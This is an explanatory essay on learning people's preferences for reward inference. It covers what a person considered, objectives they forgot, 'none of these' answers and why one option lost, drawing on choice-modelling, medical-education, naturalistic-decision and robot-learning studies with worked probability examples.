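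What people notice can depend on their tastes too, so even an accurate list of what they considered can mislead. Carson and Louviere describe a shopper who ignores everything above a certain price and then reports the remaining options correctly. Prices on that list hardly vary, so price seems unimportant even if it influenced the purchase most. In the peanut example, if 80% of shoppers who like value look at the cheap packs, compared with 20% of those who like flashy ones, an accurate "I did not see it" is no longer uninformative. It raises the belief in "likes flashy" to 0.80, because a shopper who likes value would probably have looked. "I saw it" raises that belief only to 0.65.

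### What choice modellers gained from asking

One way to use a stated consideration set is to treat the list as a set of choices. Carson and Louviere credit Horowitz and Louviere (1995) with showing that, if the same preferences determine both what people consider and what they finally choose, then a person prefers every option on their list to every option off it. Listing 4 products out of 25 therefore gives 84 comparisons, while the final choice among the four adds only three. This avoids the selection problem, but it assumes the person knew about the other 21 products. If they overlooked some, it counts those oversights as dislikes.

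*The value of consideration data in a discrete choice experiment* (Assele, Meulders and Vandebroek, 2022) comes closest to testing the update rule. People sometimes choose an option they didn't include in their stated consideration set. Some researchers therefore ignore the stated sets, and others delete the inconsistent answers. Assele and colleagues instead treat the real consideration set as unknown and the stated set as imperfect evidence about it. Their model also lets people differ in what they consider and what they prefer.

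In simulations, they compared this model with one that also allowed for unknown consideration sets but used only people's choices. The stated sets "barely" improved the estimates of average preferences. Including a separate consideration stage helped more, but only when features had sufficiently different effects on what people considered and what they chose. When the effects were similar, a standard model that ignored consideration did just as well.

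This suggests that asking will not greatly improve what a system learns, but the finding may not apply to a household robot. Assele and colleagues measured how well the models recovered a population's average preferences. A researcher with many choices from many people can learn something about which options they considered from the pattern of choices. A robot that has seen one purchase by one shopper cannot do this, and its task is to learn what that shopper likes. The shopper's answer changes the robot's estimate from 0.63 to either 0.88 or 0.50. Whether that justifies interrupting the shopper depends on what the robot would do differently.

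### Medical students who don't volunteer their alternatives

Doctors who teach students have a problem similar to the robot's. A student presenting a patient tends to recite the facts and leave out the reasoning, so the teacher hears a diagnosis without learning what else the student thought it might be. In the *one-minute preceptor*, a five-step teaching method from 1992, the teacher gets the student to commit to a diagnosis, probes for the evidence behind it, teaches a general rule, reinforces what the student did right and corrects mistakes. In the probing step, the teacher can ask which other diagnoses the student considered and why they seemed less likely.

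Fagundes, Ibiapina and colleagues (2020), in *Case presentation methods*, compared this with SNAPPS, in which the student leads and has to present and compare the possible diagnoses without being asked. They randomly assigned 60 Brazilian medical students to the two methods. Each student presented one simple and one complex case to a paediatrician, working from written notes about real patients.

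Students in the two groups named similar numbers of alternative diagnoses. In the complex case, students averaged 2.5 with the one-minute preceptor and 2.9 with SNAPPS, a difference that was not statistically significant. The groups differed much more in whether students brought up alternatives on their own.

| Students who gave alternative diagnoses | One-minute preceptor | SNAPPS |
|---|---|---|
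| Simple case, unprompted | 5 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Simple case, in total | 23 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Complex case, unprompted | 17 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Complex case, in total | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

In the simple case, 18 students had alternatives but waited for the teacher to ask. A teacher who took their silence to mean that they had considered nothing else would have been wrong about most of the group, even though the researchers had told all the students beforehand to present alternatives. People who give feedback to an AI system usually get no such instruction, so their silence is probably even weaker evidence of what they considered.

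SNAPPS shows that a system may not need to ask every time. After a 30-minute lesson, and with a pocket card of the steps, nearly all the students volunteered their alternatives. They also raised more questions and doubts than students in one-minute preceptor sessions (an average of 1.7 compared with 0.9 in the complex case). Both kinds of session took about as long, roughly seven to nine minutes. An overseer who gives a lot of feedback could learn a similar routine.

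The trial has some weaknesses as evidence about asking. It had no group whose teacher asked nothing, so it can't show how much the questions added. The paediatrician who taught the sessions was also one of the two people who scored the recordings. Nobody checked whether the students had thought of the alternatives before they settled on a diagnosis. Some may have come up with them on the spot because the teacher wanted a list, which would make the list a poor guide to the consideration set.

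### Experts who considered nothing else

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire commanders, who had 23 years of experience on average, about how they chose between options in 32 emergencies. They identified 156 decision points, or moments when the commander could have done something else.

The interviewers expected to hear about difficult choices, but found evidence that the commander had compared options at fewer than 12% of the decision points. At more than 80%, the commander recognised the type of situation and knew what to do without considering any alternative. The interviewers had looked for a comparison first and accepted other explanations only when they couldn't find one, so any bias in their questions should have worked against this result.

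When the interviewers asked what other options they had had, the commanders usually couldn't name any. The interviewers then asked what a foolish novice might have considered, and sometimes suggested options themselves. This was reasonable because they wanted to confirm that a decision had been possible. But if a system is meant to learn what the commander rejected, adding those options to the consideration set would be a mistake.

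An order from a commander with 23 years of experience is surely good evidence about how to fight that fire, even if the commander considered nothing else. But under the simple update rule, a robot that accepts that the commander considered nothing else learns nothing from the order. The rule fails here because it assumes that what comes to mind is unrelated to what the person values, when experience has taught the commander to think of good options first. As with the bargain hunter who looks at cheap packs, the system needs a model of how the consideration set came about, and "nothing else" may mean that the answer was obvious.

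The fire study gave rise to the *critical decision method*, an interview technique that Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, recommend for studying highly skilled people who work under time pressure. Its use has since spread to healthcare and the military, according to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*. The interviewer goes through one real, unusual incident four times, as Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, explains:

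1. The expert briefly describes what happened.
2. The expert places the events on a timeline, which helps the interviewer notice inconsistencies.
3. The interviewer asks about each decision, including what the expert saw, what they were trying to achieve, which options they had and why they rejected the others.
4. The expert compares their own performance with what a novice might have done.

The question about options is "What other courses of action were considered, or were available to you?" This wording does not distinguish the options the person considered (the consideration set) from the options they had (the choice set). That is a problem for reward inference, and asking about the two separately would fix it.

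Asking only about actions can also miss the alternatives that mattered. Klein describes a naval commander in the Persian Gulf in 1988. Two Iranian fighter jets had approached his ship and locked their radar onto it or the ship it was escorting. The commander seems to have had two options, to fire or to hold fire, but he mostly thought about whether the pilots meant to attack or only to harass him. He couldn't imagine that pilots preparing an attack would make themselves so conspicuous, and once he had decided that they were harassing him, the response was fairly clear. A robot that asked him only "What else did you consider doing?" would have missed the explanation he rejected, that the pilots meant to attack. It would have done better to ask "What else did you think might be going on?"

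The method can uncover things people can't explain when asked in general terms. Klein recounts a study of nurses who could often tell that a very premature baby was developing an infection before blood tests showed it. When researchers asked how, the nurses put it down to experience or intuition. Questions about particular cases brought out the signs they had used, some of which had never appeared in the medical or nursing literature. The head of the unit then asked one of the researchers to teach those signs to the same nurses. The study is only indirect evidence that the method recovers consideration sets, because the nurses described signs rather than rejected options. It does suggest that a system should ask about the purchase a shopper has just made before asking how they usually shop.

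An interview of this kind needs a skilled interviewer and, by Klein's estimate, takes 45 minutes to an hour per incident. Researchers can still use it on a larger scale. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues describe interviews held after simulated emergencies, in which 102 anaesthesiologists discussed their decisions, but they found it difficult to standardise the technique across a large team. Software could ask everyone the same questions, but nobody could spend an hour on each of the thousands of judgments used to train a language model.

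### People who rate language-model answers

No known study asks people who rate language-model answers what else they considered and then tests whether their replies improve what the model learns. The closest work collects other information about how raters decide. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) records how people read two answers as well as which one they chose. The reading record could show that someone barely looked at the answer they rejected, but not that they had a third answer in mind.

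*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) lets raters explain their choices in optional notes, but the choices themselves were unstable. When ten raters judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If all the pairs were equally hard and nobody called a tie, this would mean raters pick their usual favourite about 80% of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Knowing exactly what a rater considered would not remove this noise.

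In an ordinary comparison, both answers are already recorded, so asking people what else they considered may add little. It is probably more useful when people write a better answer themselves. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset of 5,386 preference pairs, and in 91% of them an expert wrote the preferred answer. The rejected answers show what the expert was improving on, but not which other answers the expert thought of writing and decided against. Those could reveal, for example, whether a short answer was short on purpose. Researchers could test this directly by asking half of such experts what else they had considered writing, training one reward model with their replies and one without, and comparing how well the two predict the experts' later choices.

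## Asking about options the person never considered

A shopper who never noticed the dull pack can't mention it when the robot asks what else they considered, and prompting their memory doesn't help because they have no memory of it. The robot has to show them the pack and ask about it now, so it must first guess what they missed. In a supermarket with thousands of products, most guesses would waste the shopper's time.

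People overlook aims as well as options. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on the cup and forget that they also want the coffee kept away from their laptop. The robot then learns a reward function that leaves out the laptop, so it misjudges every path that passes near it.

### What people forget they want

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, measured how many of their own objectives people leave out. In one study, 28 business students looking for a summer internship had a week to think about what they wanted from it, with a reminder partway through. After writing down their objectives, they saw a list of 29 possible ones, such as "is challenging" and "compensates me well". They ticked those that mattered to them and marked which of these they had already thought of. On average, they ticked 14.8 objectives. They had already thought of 6.8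 of these and had missed 7.9.

A few days later, the students rated the importance of each objective they had ticked, on a scale from 1 to 9. The missed objectives averaged 6.8, nearly as high as the 7.4 for those they had thought of. In a separate study, 70 executive students listed their objectives for choosing a business school and ranked their top ten a week later. Of these students, 35% had not listed the objective they ranked first.

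To check whether people tick anything that sounds sensible, the researchers added an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, to the internship ratings. It averaged only 2.9, compared with 4.7 for an objective that just five students had ticked. The students evidently distinguished between the objectives, but this doesn't prove that they held the missed objectives before they saw the list.

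People can recover some of what they missed if someone convinces them that their list is incomplete. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked 295 business students to list their objectives for an internship. The students listed an average of 6.4 each, then received one of six prompts. One group only reviewed its list. The others first read a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives at the first attempt, and that the ones they miss are just as important.

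| Prompt | Objectives added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, and add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, and add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, and add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, with four category names | 3.56 | 81% |

Most of the gain came from the warning. Category names, such as "tangible benefits", seemed to help a little more, but the difference from the warning alone was not statistically significant. Asking for a larger number of objectives produced longer lists, and students rated the objectives they added about as highly as their original ones, so the additions don't seem to have been padding.

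Showing people examples first may make them overlook more of their own objectives. In another of these experiments, students who saw four sample objectives before they began missed 10.8 of the objectives they later ticked, compared with 7.9 for students who saw no samples. The samples were rather alike (three concerned reputation or ranking), and Bond and colleagues suggest that examples can anchor people to what they have just read. A system should therefore let people make their own list first, then warn them that it is probably incomplete, and then offer suggestions. The suggestions are still needed because, even after the prompts that worked, students recognised many objectives on the researchers' list that they had not written down.

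### Inventing behaviour to ask about

For most robot tasks, nobody has listed everything that might matter. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early way round this called ReQueST, which generates hypothetical behaviour for the user to judge.

ReQueST first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and uses it to generate imaginary trajectories. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and several neural networks learn to predict these labels. The process repeats until the user is satisfied with the predictions, and the robot acts on them only after that.

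Ideally, each question would be the one whose answer most improves the robot's later behaviour, but that is too expensive to calculate. ReQueST instead generates four kinds of trajectory:

- ones on which the networks disagree most
- ones they predict the user will like most, which can expose behaviour that the system wrongly thinks is good
- ones they predict the user will like least, which test whether it recognises danger
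- ones that differ most from anything the user has already labelled.

For each kind, it looks for the trajectory

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau} \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J(\tau)$ measures how well a trajectory fits the kind (for example, how much the networks disagree about it), $p(\tau)$ is how probable the trajectory is under the learned model, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic it has to be.

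Asking about things that have never happened can help, as one test shows. During training, a simulated agent started in the bottom left corner of a map, close to its goal, and rarely went to the top right, where there was a trap. Methods that queried the user only about behaviour from the training environment therefore didn't learn about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time when they later had to start from the top right. ReQueST could query the user about any position on the map. It learned to recognise every unsafe position without visiting one, and its agent never entered the trap.

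Reddy and colleagues had put the trap where ordinary training would miss it, so the size of the advantage is weak evidence about other tasks. The use of simulated users is a more serious limit. They labelled every situation correctly, however strange, but a real person may not know how to label an impossible scene. In a car-racing game, ReQueST worked best when its questions stayed realistic. It also needs a model that can represent whatever the person overlooked, so it cannot generate a question about a laptop if its model has never included one.

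### Finding what a demonstration left out

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) proposes *Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying*, a method that looks for gaps in what a person has already shown. Suppose someone demonstrates carrying coffee ten times. The cup is upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies a lot. The person may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

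The researchers extend the Boltzmann-rational model so that people can attend to some features of a task more than others:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i \, \theta_i \, \phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

Here $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the value of feature $i$ for a path $\tau$, such as the path's total distance from the laptop. $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about that feature, and $\beta_i$ is how reliably the demonstrations reflect it. Only the product of $\beta_i$ and $\theta_i$ affects the demonstrations. A person who doesn't care about the laptop ($\theta_i = 0$) produces the same kind of paths as one who cares but wasn't attending to it ($\beta_i = 0$), so the robot has to ask which is the case.

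To decide what to ask about, the robot calculates the sample variance of each feature across the $n$ demonstrations,

$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(\phi_i(\tau_j) - \bar{\phi}_i\right)^2$$

where $\bar{\phi}_i$ is the feature's average. A high variance suggests that the person wasn't controlling the feature. What counts as high depends on the feature, so the robot simulates demonstrators who do and don't pursue it and compares the observed variance with both groups. It then picks the set of neglected features that best explains all the variances together.

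For example, suppose that in sets of ten demonstrations, the variance of the distance to the laptop averages 1 for people who attend to the laptop and 4 for people who don't. Suppose too that both cases are equally likely beforehand and that the variances follow scaled chi-squared distributions, as they roughly do in the researchers' simulations. Then the probability that the person neglected the laptop is 5% if the observed variance is 1, 63% if it is 2, and 98% if it is 3.

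Features that don't matter also vary widely, and questions about them would waste the user's time. So a language model first reads a description of the task and removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then tells the user what it is unsure about, for example "distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.

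The robot gives the old and new demonstrations separate attention weights. For the old ones, it sets $\beta_i$ low for the neglected feature and high for everything else. For the new ones, it does the reverse, because someone concentrating on the laptop may let the cup tilt even though they still care about spills.

Merker and colleagues tested the questions on 12 people, who guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug across a table. Each person taught the robot in three ways. The robot simply asked for demonstrations in one, first performed the task as it currently understood it in another, and named the feature it was unsure about in the third. The researchers added each person's demonstrations to a fixed initial set and measured how much the reward of the robot's preferred paths changed, as a fraction of the difference in reward between the best and worst available paths. They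 also gave participants a standard workload questionnaire.

| What the robot did first | Change in reward | Workload score | Time per demonstration | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 17.3 s | 2 |
| Performed the task itself | −0.016 | 28.3 | 14.6 s | 5 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 16.6 s | 5 |

The robot improved only when it named the feature, and the advantage of this approach over the other two was statistically significant. The improvement was small, about 2% of the range, and it depended on the attention weights, which the main comparison used only in that condition. Without the weights, the change in that condition was −0.017, no better than in the others. When all three conditions used the weights, the differences between them were no longer significant.

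The researchers argue that the robot is justified in using the weights only if it has named a feature, because otherwise it doesn't know what the person was attending to. The argument is fair, but it changes what the result means. The question seems to have helped mainly with how the robot interpreted the new demonstrations, and there is much less evidence that it improved the demonstrations themselves.

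Most people reported emphasising the feature the robot had named, and they controlled the other features less closely, which the weights are meant to allow for. But they interpreted the request in different ways. When told that the robot was unsure about the distance to the laptop, some demonstrated a safe working distance and others stayed as far away as they could. Their demonstrations became more varied on the feature the robot had asked about.

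The study is a weak test of whether such questions recover forgotten aims. The researchers told participants all four objectives at the start and reminded them before each condition, so nobody had to discover that the laptop mattered. The questions also always named the right feature, so the variance test has been tried only in simulation. There it beat random requests in most of the cases tested and did nearly as well as a version that was given the features the demonstrator had neglected.

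The questions didn't significantly change the workload of teaching or the time it took, perhaps because participants had to move the same arm through the same task whatever the robot said. Merker and colleagues expect the savings to come from needing fewer demonstrations, but they fixed the number in this study, so they couldn't measure this. Some of the people who preferred to watch the robot's attempt said it gave them something concrete to fix.

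The robot also never asks the person whether the laptop matters. It requests demonstrations on the assumption that it does, based on a language model's output that it probably does. The researchers suggest first naming the feature and asking whether the person cares about it. Answering that would take less effort than giving three more demonstrations, and it would let people who don't care say so.

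### When the answer is "none of these"

Suppose a robot asks a shopper to choose between two packs of salted peanuts, but the shopper wants unsalted ones. If the shopper has to choose, they will pick the less bad pack, and the robot will have no sign that anything is missing. Letting people answer "none of these" can provide that sign.

We can interpret the answer only if we know what happens when the person takes nothing. *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (2026) treats this *outside option* as a threshold, where a product is acceptable if the person prefers it to receiving no product. "None of these" then means every product on offer falls below the threshold.

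Suppose the robot thinks there is a 45% chance that the shopper likes flashy packs, a 45% chance that they like value and a 10% chance that they want something neither pack offers. A pack has reward 1 if it is what the shopper wants and 0 otherwise, buying nothing has reward 0.5, and $\beta = 5$. A shopper who likes one of the packs says "none of these" with probability

$$\frac{e^{2.5}}{e^5 + e^0 + e^{2.5}} = 0.075$$

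while a shopper who wants something else does so with probability 0.86. The answer therefore raises the probability that the wanted option is missing from 0.10 to 0.56. If there is another good shop next door and buying nothing here has reward 0.9, the same answer raises it only to 0.22, because people with somewhere else to go turn down acceptable offers more often.

A robot that had considered only the first two hypotheses would stay at 50% for each and learn nothing. It could still detect that its observation was very unlikely under both. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) uses this kind of signal to make a robot learn less from a physical correction, such as a push, that none of its hypotheses explains well. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) applies the same idea to demonstrations.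 Learning less avoids a wrong conclusion but doesn't identify what is missing, so when the person answers "none of these", the robot should ask an open question about what they wanted instead.

A system can also conclude that none of its options fit before it asks anyone. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot that generates ten possible plans and predicts the outcome of each. A model that handles both images and text then compares these outcomes with the user's instruction, and "none of the above" is always one of its possible answers. The robot keeps every answer whose probability passes a threshold, which the researchers set using labelled examples. If only one plan remains, the robot carries it out. If several answers remain, it asks the user what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the user to take over and correct its movements.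 In a task of putting a cup in a bin, people had to intervene during 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when they watched and decided when to step in.

The threshold is needed because models often fail to reject every option when none is correct. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave four language models selection problems that included a "none of the above" option. None of them chose it when the problem had a solution. When the problem had no solution, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time and a Claude 4.5 model only 3% of the time. Newer models may do better, but anyone who relies on a model to detect missing options should measure how often it does.

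### Revealing a preference or creating one

If the robot points out the dull pack and the shopper decides to buy it, the robot may have revealed a preference the shopper already had. It may also have created one by drawing attention to the pack or seeming to recommend it. Survey researchers have long worried about such effects. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews features of survey questions, including whether they offer a middle alternative.

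Reminding people of something they already know can change their choice. In *Opportunity Cost Neglect* (2009), Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues asked 150 students whether they would buy a DVD for $14.99. When the other option was "not buy", 75% said they would buy it, but this fell to 55% when the other option was to keep the $14.99 for other purchases, even though the choice was the same. The effect also appeared with real money. Students who had just earned $10 could buy a $10 mug or a $3.99 one, and the share who chose the cheaper mug rose from 40% to 60% when its description mentioned the $6.01 they would have left.

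Later experiments found smaller effects. Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *Opportunity cost neglect*, combined 39 experiments and estimated a small average effect of 0.22 standard deviations. The estimate fell to 0.16 without the original experiments, and there were signs that studies with null or opposite results had gone unpublished. A neutral reminder probably changes only a minority of choices.

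Specific suggestions are more troubling, because their effect depends on what is suggested. Frederick and colleagues found that telling people they would save $300 by choosing a cheaper stereo had much less influence when the message included an unattractive example of how to spend the money, a weekend in Des Moines, Iowa. In another study, adding a $300 video recorder to the cheaper stereo made it more attractive than saying nothing about the $300 difference in price, even though the $300 could have bought the recorder or anything else. Frederick and colleagues mention both studies only briefly and give no figures. The suggestion made one use of the money vivid, and people drawn to the bundle gave up the other uses without becoming better informed about their options.

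One reply to the objection is that a preference formed after seeing more of the options may be a better target than the original one. The students already knew they could spend $14.99 on something else, so the reminder only made them more likely to consider a fact they themselves treated as relevant. A household robot that bought the DVD because its owner had forgotten about the alternatives would be repeating the owner's oversight. Maguire and colleagues likewise describe neglecting opportunity costs as a way of missing good or even superior alternatives.

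This reply works better for the neutral reminder than for the video recorder, and even a neutral reminder doesn't guarantee a better choice. Frederick and colleagues point out that reminders steer people away from expensive, high-quality products, which buyers rarely regret. They add that buyers may feel little regret because they are still neglecting what else the money could have bought. Maguire and colleagues cite an argument that people under external constraints can exaggerate the value of what they are giving up.

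The preference the robot needs depends on what it is trying to learn. To interpret an earlier purchase, it must leave out any pack it pointed out afterwards, since such a pack is like the options that interviewers suggested to the fire commanders. To learn what to buy next, it needs the shopper's choice between the two packs.

Confusing the two can make the robot lose the information in a useful answer. Suppose the shopper bought the flashy pack without seeing the dull one, then chooses the dull one when the robot shows them both. With $\beta = 2$ and equal prior beliefs, the first purchase is uninformative and the second choice lowers the probability that the shopper likes flashy packs to 0.12. If the robot instead adds the dull pack to the first consideration set, the two choices cancel out and the probability ends at 0.50.

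The robot can also allow for the influence of its own suggestion. Accepting a suggestion is weaker evidence of what a shopper likes than an unprompted choice, and rejecting one is stronger evidence. If suggesting a pack makes it seem 0.5 better on the same reward scale, a shopper who accepts the dull pack has a 0.22 probability of liking flashy packs, rather than 0.12. For a shopper who turns it down, the probability is 0.94 rather than 0.88.

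A system can measure the size of this influence. It could vary which alternatives it suggests and how it describes them, since a preference that appears only with one wording is a poor guide to the next purchase. It could repeat the question later, when the suggestion is no longer fresh. And it could occasionally suggest something the person almost certainly doesn't want, as Bond and colleagues did with the mentoring objective, to see how often people agree with whatever it suggests.

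## Asking why the other option lost

Suppose the robot has learned that the peanut shopper saw both packs, and that this time the shopper put the flashy one back and bought the dull one. Without knowing what was wrong with the flashy pack, the robot can't tell which other products the shopper would turn down. It could ask, "Why did you buy that one?"

The shopper might reply "I was hungry". This is true but doesn't help the robot, because either pack would have dealt with the hunger. The answer explains why the shopper bought peanuts rather than nothing, but the robot needs to learn why they bought the dull pack rather than the flashy one. The psychologist Denis Hilton wrote that "Every why question thus has an implicit rather than built into it" (quoted in Merhout and Inclezan, 2026, *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*).

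The philosopher Peter Lipton called the option after "rather than" the *foil*. A good answer identifies a difference between what happened and the foil, so the right answer depends on the foil. The shopper may have bought the dull pack rather than the flashy one because it was cheaper, and rather than a bag of cashews because they are allergic to cashews. To learn why a particular option lost, a robot should therefore name that option in the question.

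In most research on explanations of this kind, machines explain their decisions to people. Merhout and Inclezan's program, for example, schedules hospital shifts under rules that each carry a penalty if broken. When someone questions a nurse's shift, the program works out a schedule without that shift and checks what penalties would have followed. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a language model to suggest why a reward model (a learned reward function for text) scores one answer above another. The suggestions can include bad reasons, such as unnecessary length.

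Here the person explains their choice to the machine, instead of the reverse. A scheduling program can remove a shift and calculate what changes, but a shopper can't rerun the purchase with a different price. They can only say what they think made the difference, and they may be wrong.

### Three explanations for one choice

A shopper who buys the dull pack might care only about its lower price, care only about its larger quantity, or just dislike flashy packaging. Suppose these explanations start out equally likely, and a pack has reward 1 if it is better on the feature that matters and 0 otherwise. With $\beta = 2$, the purchase has a probability of 0.88 under each explanation, so each explanation keeps its probability of one-third, even if we watch the shopper choose between the same two packs again.

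The difference matters when another shop sells a flashy pack for less than a dull one of the same size. A shopper who cares about price would buy the flashy pack, one who dislikes flashy packaging would not, and one who cares only about quantity would have no preference.

Judgments of text have the same problem. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out that people who choose between two chatbot answers may weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, but the reward model receives only a label for the winner.

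One solution is to find options that differ in a single feature. The scene edits that Ngui and colleagues collect are like this, since only the object that moved can explain the edit. But real products and chatbot answers usually differ in several ways. Asking "Why the dull pack rather than the flashy one?" can separate the explanations without a new pair of options. If the shopper answers "It was cheaper", and price was the only thing that mattered, we can rule out the other two explanations.

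### Naming the deciding feature

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added this kind of question to ordinary comparisons. Their system shows two ways a simulated car could drive and asks which the person prefers. It then asks, "Which feature is most responsible for the difference in your preference", with a fixed list of features to choose from. The probability that the person names feature $f$ is

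$$P(f \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta' \, \theta_f \, |\Delta_f|)}{\sum_i \exp(\beta' \, \theta_i \, |\Delta_i|)}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the two options in feature $i$, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about that feature, and $\beta'$ is how reliably people name the right one. This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, with reasons in place of options. The system multiplies this probability by the probability of the choice itself and updates its beliefs as usual.

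In most of their simulations with imperfect users, Basu and colleagues set the learner's $\beta'$ to 2.5. With that value, the answer "price" raises the probability of the price explanation for the peanuts from 0.33 to $e^{2.5}/(e^{2.5} + 2) = 0.86$, and lowers the other two to 0.07 each.

The formula doesn't depend on which option won. If someone prefers the first car but names a feature on which the second car was better, the system still gives the answer full weight. Basu and colleagues chose this version because it allows for people making a mistake in the comparison but still naming the right feature. They also mention a stricter version that accepts only features favouring the winner.

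The researchers tested the questions on ten students, who each answered 20 comparisons with reasons and 20 without. The system learned one reward function from each set. When the students compared the two resulting driving styles in ten new situations, they chose the one based on reasons 74% of the time. This is encouraging, but the students gave up to twice as many answers when the system asked for reasons, because the two sets were matched by number of comparisons, not answers.

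More surprisingly, people in a pilot study made more reliable comparisons when the system also asked for reasons, with an estimated $\beta$ of 5.65 rather than 1.6. For two options whose rewards differ by 0.5, this means picking the better one 94% of the time rather than 69%. Thinking about reasons may have made people choose more carefully. However, when the system was going to ask for a reason, it also tended to choose pairs that differed in very few features, which may have been easier to judge.

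The students rated the questions' usefulness at 5.8 out of 7, and agreed even more strongly that the questions helped them compare the options. Basu and colleagues also asked whether the questions were annoying, but they summarise the experience with an average of 6.0 across all their statements about it, which doesn't show how annoying the students found them.

Letting people say "I don't know" improved learning in simulation. For one test reward function, the system gave a total probability of 0.6 to reward functions close to the true one when users had to name a feature every time, and 0.8 when they could skip. The figure fell to 0.23 when the researchers tried to choose questions that users would be less likely to skip. They suspect their rule for choosing questions works badly with their model of skipping, so for now it seems better to accept "I don't know" than to choose questions to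 avoid it.

### Learning from what people leave out

A shopper who says "It was cheaper" has also *not* mentioned the packaging or the quantity. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, treat this silence as information. They ask people to choose between two mushrooms, to say which mushroom they prefer on each feature, such as colour or smell, and to describe in words what mattered. The reward model learns from the overall choices and the feature choices together by minimising

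$$(1 - w)\,L_{\text{choice}} + w\,L_{\text{feature}}$$

where each $L$ measures how badly the model predicts that kind of answer, and $w = 0.5$ worked best.

The system then assumes that any feature the person didn't mention was irrelevant to the choice. It swaps the values of those features between the two mushrooms, keeps the same winner and adds the result to the training data. If the mushrooms differ in six features and the person mentions two, there are $2^4 = 16$ ways to swap or not swap the other four, so one answer becomes 16 comparisons.

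Some of these new comparisons may be false. After "It was cheaper", the system would conclude that the shopper also prefers a cheap, flashy pack with few peanuts to an expensive, plain pack with many. But suppose the shopper gives a weight of 1 to a low price and 0.6 each to a large quantity and plain packaging. Price was the most important reason for the original choice, and the shopper didn't need to mention the other two because they also favored the chosen pack. Once both are swapped, the cheap pack is ahead by 1 on price but behind by 1.2 on the other two, so the shopper would choose the expensive pack, and one of the three new comparisons is wrong.

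This suggests that the method should work best when few features matter. In Peng and colleagues' simulations with six features, its advantage over plain comparisons was largest when only one affected the reward. It also learned faster than plain comparisons in a flight-booking task, where real people provided the descriptions and GPT-4 identified which features they referred to.

In a study of 36 people, the method again beat plain comparisons. But the researchers had given participants the reward functions and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score, so they could read the deciding features off a formula instead of working them out by introspection, as a shopper has to.

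The study also compared the burden of different questions. Participants who judged every feature found their preferences harder to describe, and took longer, than participants who only compared mushrooms. Those who also gave a description in words showed no significant increase in difficulty or time, even though they had the most to do. With 12 people in each group, this may be due to chance differences between the groups.

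### Asking whether a detail matters

Sometimes people can see that one outcome is worse than another but don't know which detail is responsible. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs but crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner might blame the coffee table or the mug's position. In a pilot study, five people watched failures like this in a simulated robot arm, and none identified the relevant details more often than chance.

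Peng and colleagues therefore have the system look for the detail and ask the person about it. The owner first demonstrates the task once. The system then searches for the smallest edit to the scene that would have made the robot act as the owner did:

$$\min_{\Delta} \; \text{number of details that } \Delta \text{ changes} \quad \text{subject to} \quad |a_t^{\Delta} - a_t^{h}| < \epsilon \; \text{ for every step } t$$

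where $\Delta$ is an edit, $a_t^{\Delta}$ is the robot's action at step $t$ in the edited scene, $a_t^{h}$ is the owner's action and $\epsilon$ is how far apart they may be. Here the edit might turn the glass mug into a ceramic one. The owner sees the crash next to this imagined success, which is called a *counterfactual demonstration*, and says whether the material should matter.

If the owner says no, the system makes copies of the demonstration with mugs of other materials and trains the robot on all of them, so one answer can replace many demonstrations. If the owner says yes, perhaps because they think of a glass mug as a different kind of object, the system makes no copies.

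Twenty people gave 240 responses about simulated tasks. They identified the detail behind a failure significantly more often when they saw a counterfactual demonstration. When the detail did matter to the task, they correctly said so 79% of the time. But the researchers had specified the goals, so this figure measures how well people apply an instruction such as "go to the blue object". Real preferences may be less clear. The mistakes are also serious, because a wrong "no" goes into every copy of the demonstration.

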